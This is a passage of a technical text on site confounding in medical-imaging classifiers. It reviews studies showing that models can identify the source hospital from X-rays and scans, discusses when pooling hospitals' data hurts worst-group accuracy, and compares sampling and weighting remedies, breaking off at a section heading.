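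In either test, a classifier can beat chance by detecting disease rather than site. Suppose a classifier in the running example detects only the disease, does so perfectly, and labels every diseased image A and every healthy one B. It would be right for 30% of A's images and 97% of B's, an average of 63.5%, compared with 50% for random guessing. The developer can rule this out by running the test separately on diseased and healthy images, so that every image in a run has the same disease label. However, B has only 300 diseased images, so a balanced test on diseased images can use no more than 300 from each hospital. The classifier can also still use differences between patients within each class, for example if A's are older or sicker than B's.

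Raw accuracy is hard to compare between studies, because guessing does better with two sites than with nine, and better still if one site supplies most of the images. Rahbar (2026), in *Site Is Decodable Before Pretraining*, therefore corrects for chance. Balanced accuracy (bAcc) is the share of images classified correctly at each site, averaged over the $K$ sites with equal weight. Guessing gives $1/K$, so the corrected score is

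$$d=\max\left(0,\ \frac{\text{bAcc}-1/K}{1-1/K}\right),$$

which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect identification. The disease detector above would score 0.27. A program that answered "NIH" for every held-out X-ray in Zech and colleagues' three-hospital test would be right 71% of the time and score 0.

Confounding by site can be substantial even when the score is middling. Suppose each image in the running example identified its hospital with 75% certainty, which corresponds to a score of 0.5. Based on the blended prevalence, the odds of disease would still be 2.8 times as high for images that point to A as for images that point to B. At 95% certainty they would be 8.8 times as high, compared with 14 times when the hospital is certain.

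### Chest X-rays in 2018 and 2023

In 2018 Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital system that a chest X-ray came from. On held-out images, it was correct for 22,050 of 22,062 from NIH, 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai and 737 of 771 from Indiana, a corrected score of about 0.98. They did not test diseased and healthy images separately, but that hardly matters with scores this high. Only about a third of Mount Sinai's images showed pneumonia, so even a perfect pneumonia detector could not have identified where the rest came from.

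Part of the signature was visible to the eye. Technicians put a metal token in the corner of the field to mark the patient's left or right side, and these tokens often appeared in a hospital-specific way. Heat maps showed that the tokens strongly influenced the network, but it could also identify the hospital without them. The network's last feature map has 49 regions, and in a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of 35.7 regions were each enough to identify NIH with at least 95% certainty. This average probably overstates how local the evidence is, since each region of a late feature map also draws on the pixels around it.

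A network distinguished images from Mount Sinai's wards and its emergency department without an error on 6,254 held-out images. It had an obvious cue, because the hospital's archive stored the emergency department's images with inverted colours, so that air looked white. A perfect score is a good reason to look through the images by hand, because part of the cause may be something easy to fix, such as an inverted colour scale.

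In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained networks to identify which collection an X-ray came from, using only a square crop from the centre of the image, well away from any corner token. They used equal numbers of X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, NIH and PadChest, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Accuracy was 99.4% for crops 128 pixels wide, 90.4% for crops 32 pixels wide and 73.0% for crops 8 pixels wide, which cover about 0.1% of a 224 × 224 image.

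From the same 8 × 8 crops, a network could tell 99.6% of the time whether an image came from the pair MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert or the pair NIH and PadChest. Anatomy seems unlikely to explain this. NIH and PadChest supply PNG files and the other two supply JPEG files, so compression may be part of the explanation, but Compton and colleagues did not test this.

They also probed the features of networks they had trained to detect disease. There were ten training sets (each of the four collections and each of the six pairs) and nine labels. For every network, they fitted one linear classifier to identify the hospital from diseased X-rays and another to identify it from healthy ones. The features separated the hospitals almost perfectly, including hospitals absent from the network's training data. The same features predicted the disease only 70–80% of the time.

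### Covering up the markers

Work from 2025 shows that removing the tokens and text is not enough to hide an image's source. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* used only X-rays taken from behind the patient, so the direction of the X-ray could not serve as a clue. A network trained on the same four collections still identified the source of at least 99.9% of the images from three of them and 89.7% of those from CheXpert.

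Dack and Dai (2025) went much further in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*. They drew 100,000 frontal X-rays from each collection, saved them all with the same format, compression and size, and standardised each image's brightness and contrast. They then cropped the images to the lungs and put black squares over the top corners, where markers usually sit. The table gives their best network's F1 scores, out of 100, under this and harsher treatments. Guessing would score about 25.

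| What the network saw | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Lung crop with corners covered | 99.3 |
| Heart and lung tissue only, everything else black | 99.0 |
| Lung crop cut into patches, patches shuffled | 97.8 |
| Lung crop shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels | 93.7 |
| Outlines of the organs only | 88.6 |
| Lung crop with all pixels shuffled | 62.5 |

Shuffling all the pixels destroys every shape and texture and leaves only the mix of grey levels. That mix alone was enough to identify the source far more often than chance. Dack and Dai concluded that most of the identifying information is in the grey levels and texture. Both are present throughout the image, so no mask can cover them without also covering the lungs, which a radiologist needs to see.

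The outlines contain no grey levels, so something else in them must reveal the source. The left lung filled 16.8% of the average PadChest image but only 12.2% of the average CheXpert image. That difference could reflect how technicians frame the picture, what kind of patients each hospital sees, or how the outlining software behaves on each collection. It could also reflect disease, since Dack and Dai did not test diseased and healthy images separately. An enlarged heart changes the outline, and by Compton and colleagues' counts, 17% of MIMIC-CXR's images carry that label but only 2.5% of NIH's do. A test within each class would be more useful for this result than for any other in the table.

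### Is the signature in the model or in the scan?

A high probe score for a pretrained network may mean that the network learned to recognise sites during pretraining, that its structure preserves site information even without training, or that the information is already plain in the raw image. To separate these possibilities, Rahbar repeated the probe on the same network with random weights and on the raw image with no network. Anyone running a probe can copy these two controls.

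The data were structural brain scans of 546 people from six sites of ABIDE-I, the autism collection. Rahbar compared three copies of one network, SwinUNETR: one pretrained on about 41,000 brain scans, one pretrained on CT scans, and one with random weights. Rahbar trained each probe on 70% of the people, tested it on the rest, and averaged the results over 50 random splits.

The corrected site score from the last layer was 0.948 for the brain-pretrained network, 0.926 for the CT-pretrained one and 0.956 for the untrained one. Rahbar then shrank the scans to 12 × 12 × 12 points, too coarse to show much anatomy, and gave these 1,728 numbers straight to the probe. The probe scored 0.95 for site but only 0.33 for sex, and it explained 7% of the variation in age. The site signature was therefore in the scans before any network processed them.

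The result held up under most of the variations Rahbar tried. Untrained networks of two other designs scored 0.92 and 0.99. Scans with 4.6 times as many points gave nearly the same scores. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network also changed the scores little, which suggests that the linear probe missed little. On six other sites from a second collection, ABIDE-II, scores were lower (0.79 to 0.88), but the untrained network again did as well as the pretrained ones.

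To check whether the sites differed only in whom they scanned, Rahbar removed the effects of age, sex and diagnosis from the features and ran the probe again. The score stayed at 0.94 for the brain-pretrained network, fell from 0.91 to 0.90 for the CT-pretrained one, and fell from 0.98 to 0.93 for the untrained one. These figures come from a single split, which can change a score by up to about 0.05. Sites may still differ in ways that nobody recorded, such as how much people moved in the scanner. Only scans of the same people at several sites would settle that, and ABIDE has none.

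Adjusting for diagnosis is a weaker safeguard than testing within each diagnosis, because it removes only the average difference between the groups. This matters little in ABIDE-I, where most sites recruited the two groups in nearly equal numbers, so a diagnosis of autism could reveal little about the site. When prevalence differs as much as it does between Hospitals A and B, a developer should also test within each diagnosis.

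In *Batch Effects In Brain Foundation Model Embeddings*, Tao, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran the test within each class. They used functional scans, which record brain activity over time, from ADHD-200, a collection for research on attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. A classifier using features from SwiFT, a pretrained network, told two of the sites apart with 100% accuracy, both among healthy people alone and among patients alone. The test groups were probably small, but the diagnosis can't have helped the classifier in either case.

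### Larger pretrained encoders

The evidence so far suggests that a foundation model trained on scans from many places does not learn to ignore where a scan came from. Using features from a foundation model called BrainLM, Tao and colleagues' classifiers identified the right site among the nine in ADHD-200 for up to 94.3% of people. The best diagnosis accuracy from the same features was 67.5%, although there were far fewer possible diagnoses than sites. The features also reflected differences that a site code would miss. One site in Beijing had collected its scans in three batches with identical scanners and settings, and the third batch still formed a distinct cluster.

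In pathology, where the images are microscope pictures of tissue, *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) measured how strongly models' features reflect the medical centre relative to the biology. For each image, it took the 50 others with the most similar features and counted how many shared its cancer type and how many shared its centre. Virchow2 was the only model in which matches on cancer type were more common than matches on centre. A probe can't show which signal is stronger, because it detects a faint signature as readily as a dominant one, provided the signature is consistent.

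*Dataset-Specific Encoding of Image Content Underlies Cross-Dataset Failure in Brain MRI* (Luu and Tuchinov, 2026) provides the widest comparison for brain scans, covering 17 public datasets and eight kinds of features. Probes identified the correct dataset with a balanced accuracy of 0.84 to 0.95, compared with 0.06 for guessing. They reached 0.94 with features from an untrained network and 0.92 with 26 simple statistics, such as brightness percentiles, sharpness and the original voxel size.

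These figures agree with Rahbar's, but the datasets differ in more than their scanners. Most cover a single disease, and seven contain only one MRI sequence, the scanner setting that determines which tissues look bright. A probe could rule out many datasets by recognising the disease or the sequence, so the scores are an upper estimate of how well it could identify a dataset from the effects of scanners and processing alone.

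Luu and Tuchinov also found an exception to Rahbar's result. A large transformer network scored 0.79 with random weights and 0.95 after pretraining on about 100,000 scans of many organs, as the foundation model 3DINO, so in that case pretraining did make the source easier to identify. Rahbar had tested only two pretrained networks, both of one design, and had not claimed that pretraining never adds site information. The untrained control is therefore worth repeating for each new model. Both studies suggest, however, that a bigger pretrained encoder won't remove the site signature, so a developer who wants it gone has to remove it deliberately.

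### What a high site score leaves open

None of these scores shows that a disease model uses the site. Rahbar's untrained network had one of the highest scores, though it had never been given a diagnosis. Compton and colleagues' single-hospital networks are even clearer evidence, because their features also separated the collections. These networks were trained on disease labels, but with images from only one collection, so they could not have learned a difference in prevalence between collections.

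The reason is that a disease classifier and a site probe can read the same features with different weights. Write $h$ for the features of an image and $w$ for the weights that the last layer of the disease classifier gives them, so that the disease score depends on $w\cdot h$. If healthy images from A and B have average features $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$, the average difference between their scores, before conversion to probabilities, is

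$$w\cdot(\mu_A-\mu_B).$$

A site probe is trained to find any consistent difference between the two sets of features, and it doesn't use $w$. This product can therefore be zero even when the two averages are far apart and the probe identifies the hospital correctly every time. We have to test the disease score itself to find out whether the product is zero and, if it isn't, whether the site causes the difference.

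A high score also does not predict that a model will fail elsewhere. In Luu and Tuchinov's comparison, the source dataset was easiest to identify from 3DINO's features, yet 3DINO was also the best at recognising the MRI sequence in datasets its probe had not seen, with a balanced accuracy of 0.72. The source was hardest to identify from the same network with random weights, which reached only 0.50 at recognising the sequence.

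A high site score does mean that a model can use the site to predict the diagnosis once prevalence differs between sites. Tao and colleagues tested classifiers for diagnosing ADHD. Accuracy was 77% within one site, 72% within another, and 61% when the two sites were pooled. In the extreme case, with only healthy people from the first site and only patients from the second, accuracy rose to 100%, and it was also 100% with the groups swapped.

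## Deciding whether to add another hospital's data

Adding a hospital's data gives a model more cases of the disease and more variety in scanners and patients. It also creates an association between site and label if the disease's prevalence at the new hospital differs from that in the existing data. Sometimes this association does more harm than the extra data does good, and training on one hospital's data produces a better model than training on data from two.

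The gain from adding another hospital's data depends on how much data the developer already has. *Federated generative event models for tokenized electronic health records* (2026), a study of health records rather than images, found that pooling institutions improved only modestly on training with one institution's complete data. Pooling helped most where local data were scarce.

### What happened when researchers added a second hospital

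Compton and colleagues measured the trade-off for chest X-rays in 2023. MIMIC-CXR, CheXpert, NIH and PadChest each supplied between 100,000 and 243,000 frontal images. Seven of the nine labels were findings such as pneumonia or cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart), one covered any of the seven, and one meant that the radiologist had found nothing. For each label, they trained one network on a single collection and another on that collection plus a second. They ran each of the 108 combinations of starting collection, added collection and label with three random seeds. These were the same networks whose features they probed for information about the hospital.

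Both networks were tested on held-out images from both hospitals. This should favour pooling, because the pooled network had trained on images from both hospitals and the other network had trained on images from only one.

They measured worst-group accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy among four groups of test images (diseased and healthy at each hospital). Overall accuracy can hide a failure in a small group. In the running example, Hospital B's 300 diseased images are 1.5% of the pool, so a model could miss all of them and still be 98.5% accurate.

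Adding the second hospital lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 settings, or 43%. Because extra images are useful in themselves, Compton and colleagues repeated the comparison with the pooled training set cut to the original size. Worst-group accuracy then fell in 51% of settings, which suggests that the extra images had hidden some of the harm from adding the second hospital. It still rose in the other 49%, probably because the added images made the training data more varied and more like the test data.

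### Signs that the networks relied on the hospital

In 37 of the 47 worsened settings, accuracy rose on the aligned cases and fell on the misaligned ones. Compton and colleagues argue that better use of the anatomy should not lower accuracy in any group. Guessing from the hospital would produce this pattern, because those guesses are right in the aligned cases.

This is good evidence of reliance, but it is indirect because the researchers did not alter the site signature in an image and measure the change in its score. It also leaves ten worsened settings unexplained. A more mundane possible cause is that adding a low-prevalence hospital makes a model less likely to label any image diseased. That would lower accuracy on diseased images and raise it on healthy ones at both hospitals. But the aligned and misaligned cases each include one diseased group and one healthy group, so a general shift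 would not normally separate them in this way.

For most diseases, the lower the prevalence in the added collection relative to the original, the worse the result. A regression on the logarithm of the ratio between the two prevalences, with a separate line for each disease, predicted changes that correlated at 0.57 with the actual changes.

The running example shows why the direction matters. Suppose a model measures the evidence in each image perfectly and calls an image diseased when its score passes 0.5, as a two-output network like theirs normally does. The table gives the likelihood ratio, calculated from the prevalences, that the evidence must exceed for the model to call an image diseased.

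| Model | Evidence needed at A | Evidence needed at B |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on A alone | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Trained on B alone | 32 | 32 |
| Trained on both, using the hospital | 2.3 | 32 |
| Trained on both, ignoring the hospital | 5.1 | 5.1 |

If the model uses hospital identity in its predictions, adding B's data to A's raises the evidence threshold for B's patients from 2.3 to 32, so the pooled model misses diseased patients at B whom the original model would have caught on moderate evidence. Adding A's data to B's leaves the threshold at B unchanged and lowers it at A. Both orders produce the same pooled data, but only adding B to A leaves diseased patients worse off than they were under the original model.

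The last row shows that pooling can do some harm even when the model doesn't rely on the hospital. A pooled model that ignored the hospital would still need stronger evidence for a positive prediction than the model trained on A, because the overall prevalence is lower. This may explain some of the falls that Compton and colleagues measured. A lower cut-off would undo falls with this cause, but no single cut-off can undo a difference between hospitals.

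Adding NIH lowered worst-group accuracy in 59% of the tasks, compared with 44% for PadChest, 37% for CheXpert and 33% for MIMIC-CXR. Prevalence doesn't fully explain these differences, because PadChest has the lowest prevalence of the four for six of the nine labels, and NIH for only two. Label quality may be part of the reason. Garcia Santa Cruz, Sölter and colleagues (2020), in *On the Composition and Limitations of Publicly Available COVID-19 X-Ray Imaging Datasets*, cite a re-examination of NIH images that could not confirm a substantial fraction of the findings.

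The effect of adding a second collection also depends on the disease. It almost always improved worst-group accuracy for cardiomegaly, but for pneumonia it brought few improvements and many large falls, even though prevalence varies more across the four collections for cardiomegaly (nearly sevenfold) than for pneumonia (about fivefold). Median worst-group accuracy was 0.36 for cardiomegaly and 0.16 for pneumonia. Compton and colleagues suggest that an enlarged heart is easier to see, so the network relies less on signs of which hospital an image came from. The Danish and British heart recordings showed a similar pattern, but Compton and colleagues did not test their explanation, and the collections may also differ in what they label as pneumonia.

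### Choosing which hospital to add

In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) studied how to choose between candidate hospitals, using intensive-care records from 12 American hospitals to predict deaths. They trained on 1,500 stays from each hospital. Adding one hospital's records raised the AUC by 0.08 at a second hospital but lowered it by 0.01 at a third. Additions tended to help more when a model trained only on the candidate's records did well at the target hospital (a correlation of 0.47).

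The researchers also trained a classifier to tell two hospitals' records apart and used its average score as a measure of distance. At one hospital, a model trained on local data alone had an AUC of 0.842. Adding data from the three closest hospitals raised it to 0.855, and adding data from the three furthest lowered it to 0.826. This measure would probably be of little use for X-rays, because a classifier can tell almost any two collections apart, so every candidate hospital would seem equally far away. A hospital can still train a model on the candidate's images and test it on its own images.

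Differences in death rates did not predict how well a model would transfer. This doesn't contradict the chest X-ray results, because Shen and colleagues measured the AUC within the target hospital. The hospital's prevalence term doesn't change that AUC, although it can change which patients pass a fixed cut-off.

### Adding cancers to a screening dataset

Developers often pool data because they have too few diseased cases. Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, tested whether this works for breast screening. Their main dataset came from the screening programme of Newfoundland and Labrador, Canada, in which only 149 of 5,997 exams had suspicious findings. They trained a linear classifier on the frozen features of a network pretrained on mammograms, then added abnormal cases from two other collections,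 CMMD (digital mammograms from China) and CBIS-DDSM (scanned films). Neither collection has any normal screening exams.

On the same held-out screening exams, the AUC was 0.737 with local training data alone. It fell to 0.644 with CMMD's cases added, 0.640 with CBIS-DDSM's and 0.620 with both. At a fixed cut-off, the pooled models caught 53% to 55% of suspicious images, compared with 66% for the local model, with little change in false alarms. The pooled models did no better when the test set included abnormal cases from the added collections, with AUCs of 0.648 to 0.653.

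The researchers blame differences between the collections and suggest that the pooled models tended to learn to recognise the source. The results on the mixed test sets are hard to reconcile with that. Every external image in those test sets was abnormal, every normal image came from Newfoundland and Labrador, and a classifier using the same frozen features could identify the source almost perfectly. A model that sorted images by source would therefore have ranked the external images far above the normal ones and scored well over 0.65, unless the test sets contained very few external images.

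The study therefore shows that pooling hurt performance, but it doesn't establish that reliance on the source was the cause. The way images were sampled may also have contributed. Each training batch had a fixed quota of 20 abnormal images, and the training data included only about 100 suspicious local exams, compared with more than a thousand from each external collection. If the sampler drew all abnormal images with equal probability, more than 90% of those in each batch came from the external collections, and the subtle findings typical of screening had little influence on training.

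### Public collections that overlap

A new dataset may contain images that the developer already has. Kirchhoff, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Collections*, compared 564,885 three-dimensional scans from 1,034 public datasets and found at least 118,487 duplicate pairs. Removing the extra copies left 524,250 scans, 7.2% fewer. Two larger collections included LiTS, a set of liver scans, and a third collection then included both of them. The true overlap is probably greater, because the researchers checked 4,000 scans by hand against their nearest unflagged matches and found that 974 of the matches were duplicates.

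Duplicates make the gain from pooling smaller than the number of images suggests. They can also put copies of test images into the training data, which inflates the results. Kirchhoff and colleagues found that repeated aggregation often weakens or erases the link between a scan and the place that produced it. Without that link, a developer cannot compute prevalence by site or a site-only baseline, so the association between site and disease stays in the pool unmeasured.

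### When a site supplies only one label

Confounding is worst when all the diseased images come from one source and all the healthy ones from another, which makes the site-only baseline 1.

To see why nothing in such data can separate disease from site, consider one feature of an image, such as its average brightness. Let its mean be $\mu$ for healthy patients at the source of the healthy images. Let the other source's scanner add $\alpha$ and the disease add $\beta$. The developer observes

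$$\text{healthy mean}=\mu,\qquad \text{diseased mean}=\mu+\alpha+\beta.$$

The difference between the two means gives the sum $\alpha+\beta$ but neither term alone. If the means are 0.50 and 0.60, the disease might account for the whole 0.10, or the scanner might. The disease could also add 0.15 while the scanner subtracts 0.05. Healthy images from the second source would separate the two terms, because their mean is $\mu+\alpha$, but the dataset has none.

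Reweighting cannot replace missing images, because a group with no images contributes nothing at any weight. It only changes how much each existing image counts in training, for example by making 300 diseased images count as much as 3,000. More images from the same two sources don't help either.

It helps if another hospital supplies both labels. Its images give an estimate of $\beta$, and subtracting that from the sum gives $\alpha$, if the disease changes images in the same way at both hospitals. Data from the site with one label can't be used to check this assumption. It is doubtful in the mammography study, where the external cases were biopsied lesions, many plainly visible.

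A site with only one label also makes testing harder, because computing a within-site AUC requires both diseased and healthy cases. *Vision-Language Model Based Multi-Expert Fusion for CT Image Classification* (2026) describes an entry to a COVID-19 challenge with chest scans from four sources. The official validation set had no positive cases from one source, so the team also used that source's 39 positive training scans to choose between models. These are a poor substitute for validation scans, because models usually do better on scans they have trained on.

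*Cross-Dataset Generalization in Breast MRI Tumor Classification via Class-Wise Dataset Mixing* (2026) deliberately created the worst case by training two networks on malignant images from one collection and negative images from another. On a third collection, the networks identified over 99% of the malignant images but had accuracies of only 50% and 53%, because they classified nearly every image as malignant. They correctly classified only about 1% and 6% of the negative images, as calculated from the published precision and recall.

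An internal test won't reveal confounding by site if its images come from the same sources as the training images. *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026) examined a public brain-tumour benchmark in which all the images without a tumour come from one source. A classifier given features with no anatomical content separated tumour from no tumour with a balanced accuracy of 0.959 on the official test set. A chest X-ray benchmark had a similar shortcut in its training data (0.992), but that shortcut was useless on the official test set (0.496).

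### The COVID-19 collections of 2020 and 2021

Early in the pandemic, researchers had few X-rays of patients with COVID-19, and many built datasets by combining separate sources. Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues traced how the public collections were connected in August 2020. One widely reused source contained images from publications and websites. About 450 of its 650 images showed COVID-19 and only 20 had no finding, so researchers who wanted images of healthy patients had to get them from another source.

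Two popular compilations took their comparison images from children aged one to five in Guangzhou. The youngest patient in the COVID-19 source was 20, so a network could separate the labels by recognising a child's chest. COVIDx, another large compilation, took its normal and ordinary pneumonia images from a subset of the NIH collection. Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues called the label in such datasets "completely confounded" with the source.

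DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, reproduced this way of building a dataset to find out what networks learned from it. They combined 408 COVID-19 images from the web source with 112,120 NIH images without COVID-19. For a fairer comparison, they built a second dataset from the Valencia region of Spain, with 1,596 positive images from several hospitals and 96,270 negative ones from PadChest. Networks trained on the web and NIH images did very well on held-out images from those sources but lost half their predictive performance on the Spanish images. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did much worse on the web and NIH images. Taking positive and negative images from the same region did not remove the confounding, because they still came from different hospitals and periods.

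To test directly whether the model relied on left–right markers, the researchers then swapped them between a positive and a negative X-ray. The positive image's predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280, and the negative image's rose by a factor of about a million. Swapping random patches of the same size had a much smaller effect. The researchers also checked other explanations for the poor transfer. Simpler models had the same performance gap, and the gap persisted when Spanish images were counted as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

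*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) later compared a model trained on COVIDx with one trained on images from Henry Ford Health in Michigan. Henry Ford's positive and negative images came from the same hospitals and months, and the two training sets were similar in size. The table shows each model's AUC on its own test set and on three other collections.

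| Trained on | Own test set | Wisconsin | Spain | US multi-centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

The model with the perfect internal score was much worse everywhere else. The datasets differ in other ways, including how COVID-19 was diagnosed, so their composition may not explain the whole gap. But a developer who chose between the models by their internal results would have picked the wrong one.

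Such datasets are still in use. *Accurate Recognition of Pneumonia and COVID-19 by Geometric Shape Normalization* (2026) used training images of adults with COVID-19 and of both adults and children without it. Accuracy was highest on uncropped images, which the paper attributes to artefacts that reveal the class. It also warns that biases from age and source may remain even in its balanced data.

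### A procedure for the decision

1. Trace each image to its original site, remove duplicates, and count the diseased and healthy images from every site, department and scanner. If a site has none of one group, leave it out of training for that label for now.

2. Compare the prevalences and compute the site-only baseline. The greatest danger is a new hospital whose prevalence is far below that of the existing data, combined with a disease that is hard to see.

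3. Train one model on the original data and another on the pool, with the same settings, and repeat with the pool cut down to the original size. Compare accuracy in all four groups at the same cut-off, along with the AUC within each hospital. A rise on aligned cases with a fall on misaligned ones points to reliance. If the model will be used only at the original hospital, the two groups there matter most. Small groups need caution. If a fifth of the images in the running example go to testing, B supplies only 60 diseased ones, and a measured accuracy of 60% could be off by about 12 points in either direction.

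4. If the pooled model does worse in a group that matters, keep the single-site model unless a remedy for the association reverses the loss. Where a group is missing, collect it from the same scanners and period as the images already in hand. For a source with only diseased images this is often feasible, since most hospitals scan many patients without the disease. If nobody can supply the missing group, the images may still be useful for pretraining, as Garcia Santa Cruz and colleagues suggest, and a source with only diseased images can still be used to test how many cases a finished model catches.

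## Equalising disease prevalence across hospitals by sampling or weighting

The most direct remedy for a site–label association is balancing, which means changing the mix of training images so that the disease is equally common at every hospital. Developers can drop images, repeat them, or weight some more heavily than others. When Zech and colleagues gave Mount Sinai and NIH the same 5% prevalence, the inflated internal AUC disappeared. But balancing works only if it acts on site and label together, and two common kinds do not.

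### Balancing by site, by label and by both

Some developers draw the same number of images from each hospital, and others draw the same number of diseased and healthy images overall. Neither method breaks the link between hospital and disease, because neither changes the odds ratio, which is the odds of disease at A divided by the odds at B. This ratio is about 13.9 in the running example and equals 1 only when the two prevalences are equal. Sampling by site multiplies a hospital's diseased and healthy counts by the same factor, so the odds at each hospital stay the same. Sampling by label multiplies the odds at both hospitals by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. Applying one method after the other doesn't change it either.

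The table gives the expected make-up of 200 training images under each rule, with the site-only baseline for that mix.

| Sampling rule | Diseased, A | Healthy, A | Diseased, B | Healthy, B | Odds ratio | Site-only AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As collected, or equal by site | 30 | 70 | 3 | 97 | 13.9 | 0.745 |
| Equal by label | 90.9 | 41.9 | 9.1 | 58.1 | 13.9 | 0.745 |
| Equal by site and equal by label, separately | 78.8 | 21.2 | 21.2 | 78.8 | 13.9 | 0.788 |
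| Equal by site and label jointly | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 1 | 0.5 |

The third row is the most likely to mislead because its totals are balanced, with half the images from each hospital and half showing disease. Prevalence is 79% at A and 21% at B, and the hospital predicts the label better than it did in the original pool. A developer therefore has to check the numbers of diseased and disease-free images at each hospital, as well as the totals.

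Balancing by site alone can stop a large hospital from dominating the training, and balancing by label alone can give a rare disease enough weight. But only joint balancing makes the label independent of the other variable, here the site, as Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) point out in *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*.

This matters for mini-batches, the small sets of images that a network trains on one at a time. Developers often fill half of each batch with diseased images. In the running example, a batch of 32 would then hold 16 diseased images, about 14.5 from A and 1.5 from B, and 16 healthy ones, about 6.7 from A and 9.3 from B. Each update would still push the network towards higher scores for A's images. Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues balanced batches in a similar way in their mammography study, using a quota of abnormal images per batch.

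Without balancing, about 62% of random batches of 32 contain no diseased image from B. A joint sampler puts eight images from each of the four groups into every batch. Some other remedies also depend on having the relevant groups in a batch. For example, Kina and Petersen compute a penalty for each label only when a batch contains every shortcut group with that label.

Stratified splits, which give the training and test parts the same mix as the whole dataset, don't remove the association either. If a developer stratifies the running example by site and label and holds out a fifth for testing, the test part contains 600 diseased and 1,400 healthy images from A, and 60 and 1,940 from B. Its odds ratio is again 13.9, so relying on the site still improves a network's test score, as in Wang and colleagues' cross-validation. Stratifying is still worthwhile, because a random split could leave very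 few of B's diseased images for testing. Developers should split the data by patient before balancing the training part, since repeating images before the split can put copies of one image in both parts.

### Dropping, repeating or weighting images

Undersampling removes images until the prevalences match. To raise B's prevalence to A's 30%, the developer keeps all 300 of B's diseased images and a random 700 of its 9,700 healthy ones. This leaves 1,000 of B's 10,000 images and reduces the pool to 11,000. Lowering A's prevalence to 3% would also equalise the two, but it would discard about 2,780 of A's 3,000 diseased images. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) formally defines a stricter version, which randomly cuts every group to the size of the smallest. With diseased and healthy images at each hospital as the four groups, this keeps 300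 images per group, or 1,200 out of 20,000.

Oversampling keeps every image and repeats the scarce ones. B's 9,700 healthy images need about 4,157 diseased ones beside them to reach 30%, so each of the 300 diseased images has to appear about 14 times. This factor equals the odds ratio because repeating the diseased images multiplies B's odds of disease by the number of times each appears.

Weighting leaves the images alone and multiplies each one's contribution to the training loss by

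$$w(y,s)=\frac{P(y)\,P(s)}{P(y,s)}.$$

The numerator is how common a combination of label and site would be if the two were independent, and the denominator is how common it is in the pool. For A's diseased images, that gives 0.165 × 0.5 / 0.15.

| Group | Images | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased, A | 3,000 | 0.55 | 1,650 |
| Healthy, A | 7,000 | 1.19 | 8,350 |
| Diseased, B | 300 | 5.5 | 1,650 |
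| Healthy, B | 9,700 | 0.86 | 8,350 |

Both hospitals now have a weighted prevalence of 16.5%, the same as the original pool. The formula works for any number of sites, as long as every site has images with both labels.

The price is that a few images carry much of the weight. Suppose some measurement varies equally from one diseased image to the next. Its weighted average is then as precise as a plain average over

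$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2}=\frac{3300^2}{3000\times0.55^2+300\times5.5^2}\approx 1{,}090$$

images. By this measure, the 3,300 diseased images carry about as much information as 1,090 equally weighted ones. Training a network isn't the same as taking an average, so the figure is only a rough guide. The next table applies the same calculation to the other methods.

| Method | Images used | Diseased images are worth | Healthy images are worth | B's share of the total weight |
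|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undersample B to 30% | 11,000 | 3,300 | 7,700 | 9% |
| Cut every group to 300 | 1,200 | 600 | 600 | 50% |
| Repeat B's diseased images | 20,000 | 845 | 16,700 | 58% |
| Weight by $w$ | 20,000 | 1,090 | 16,260 | 50% |

Undersampling appears to lose little by this measure because it gives B little weight. Weighting can do the same. Multiplying all of a hospital's weights by one factor doesn't change its prevalence, so a developer can give B's images a tenth of the weights above. Every diseased image then counts equally and the 3,300 keep their full value, but B supplies only 9% of the total weight. That may be a good trade-off for a model meant mainly for A, but probably not for one that has to work on B's scanners.

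Unlike dropping images, repeating or upweighting them may also lead a network to memorise the 300 diseased images it sees again and again. On a small artificial problem in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021), undersampling worked, while drawing the groups with equal probability worked only if training stopped early enough. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) later found that balancing classes by repeating or upweighting examples could make worst-group accuracy collapse during training. This happened on the two most imbalanced datasets it tested, one of face photographs and one of online comments. The paper attributes the collapse to overfitting to the rarest group within the rarer class, which in the running example would be B's diseased patients.

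The problem is worse in very large networks. A network that can fit every training image perfectly can bring the loss close to zero whatever the weights are, so the weights have little effect. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026), a software library for handling changes in where data come from, summarises the earlier evidence in the same way. In such networks, undersampling can work where upweighting fails, although both do well on common benchmarks. Almost none of this evidence comes from medical scans, so a developer who prefers weights should at least monitor accuracy on B's diseased validation images during training.

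Balancing also changes what the scores mean. After undersampling to a prevalence of 30%, an uninformative image from hospital B gets a score of about 30%, though only 3% of the hospital's patients have the disease. The scores need correcting before anyone reads them as probabilities.

### Results on chest X-rays

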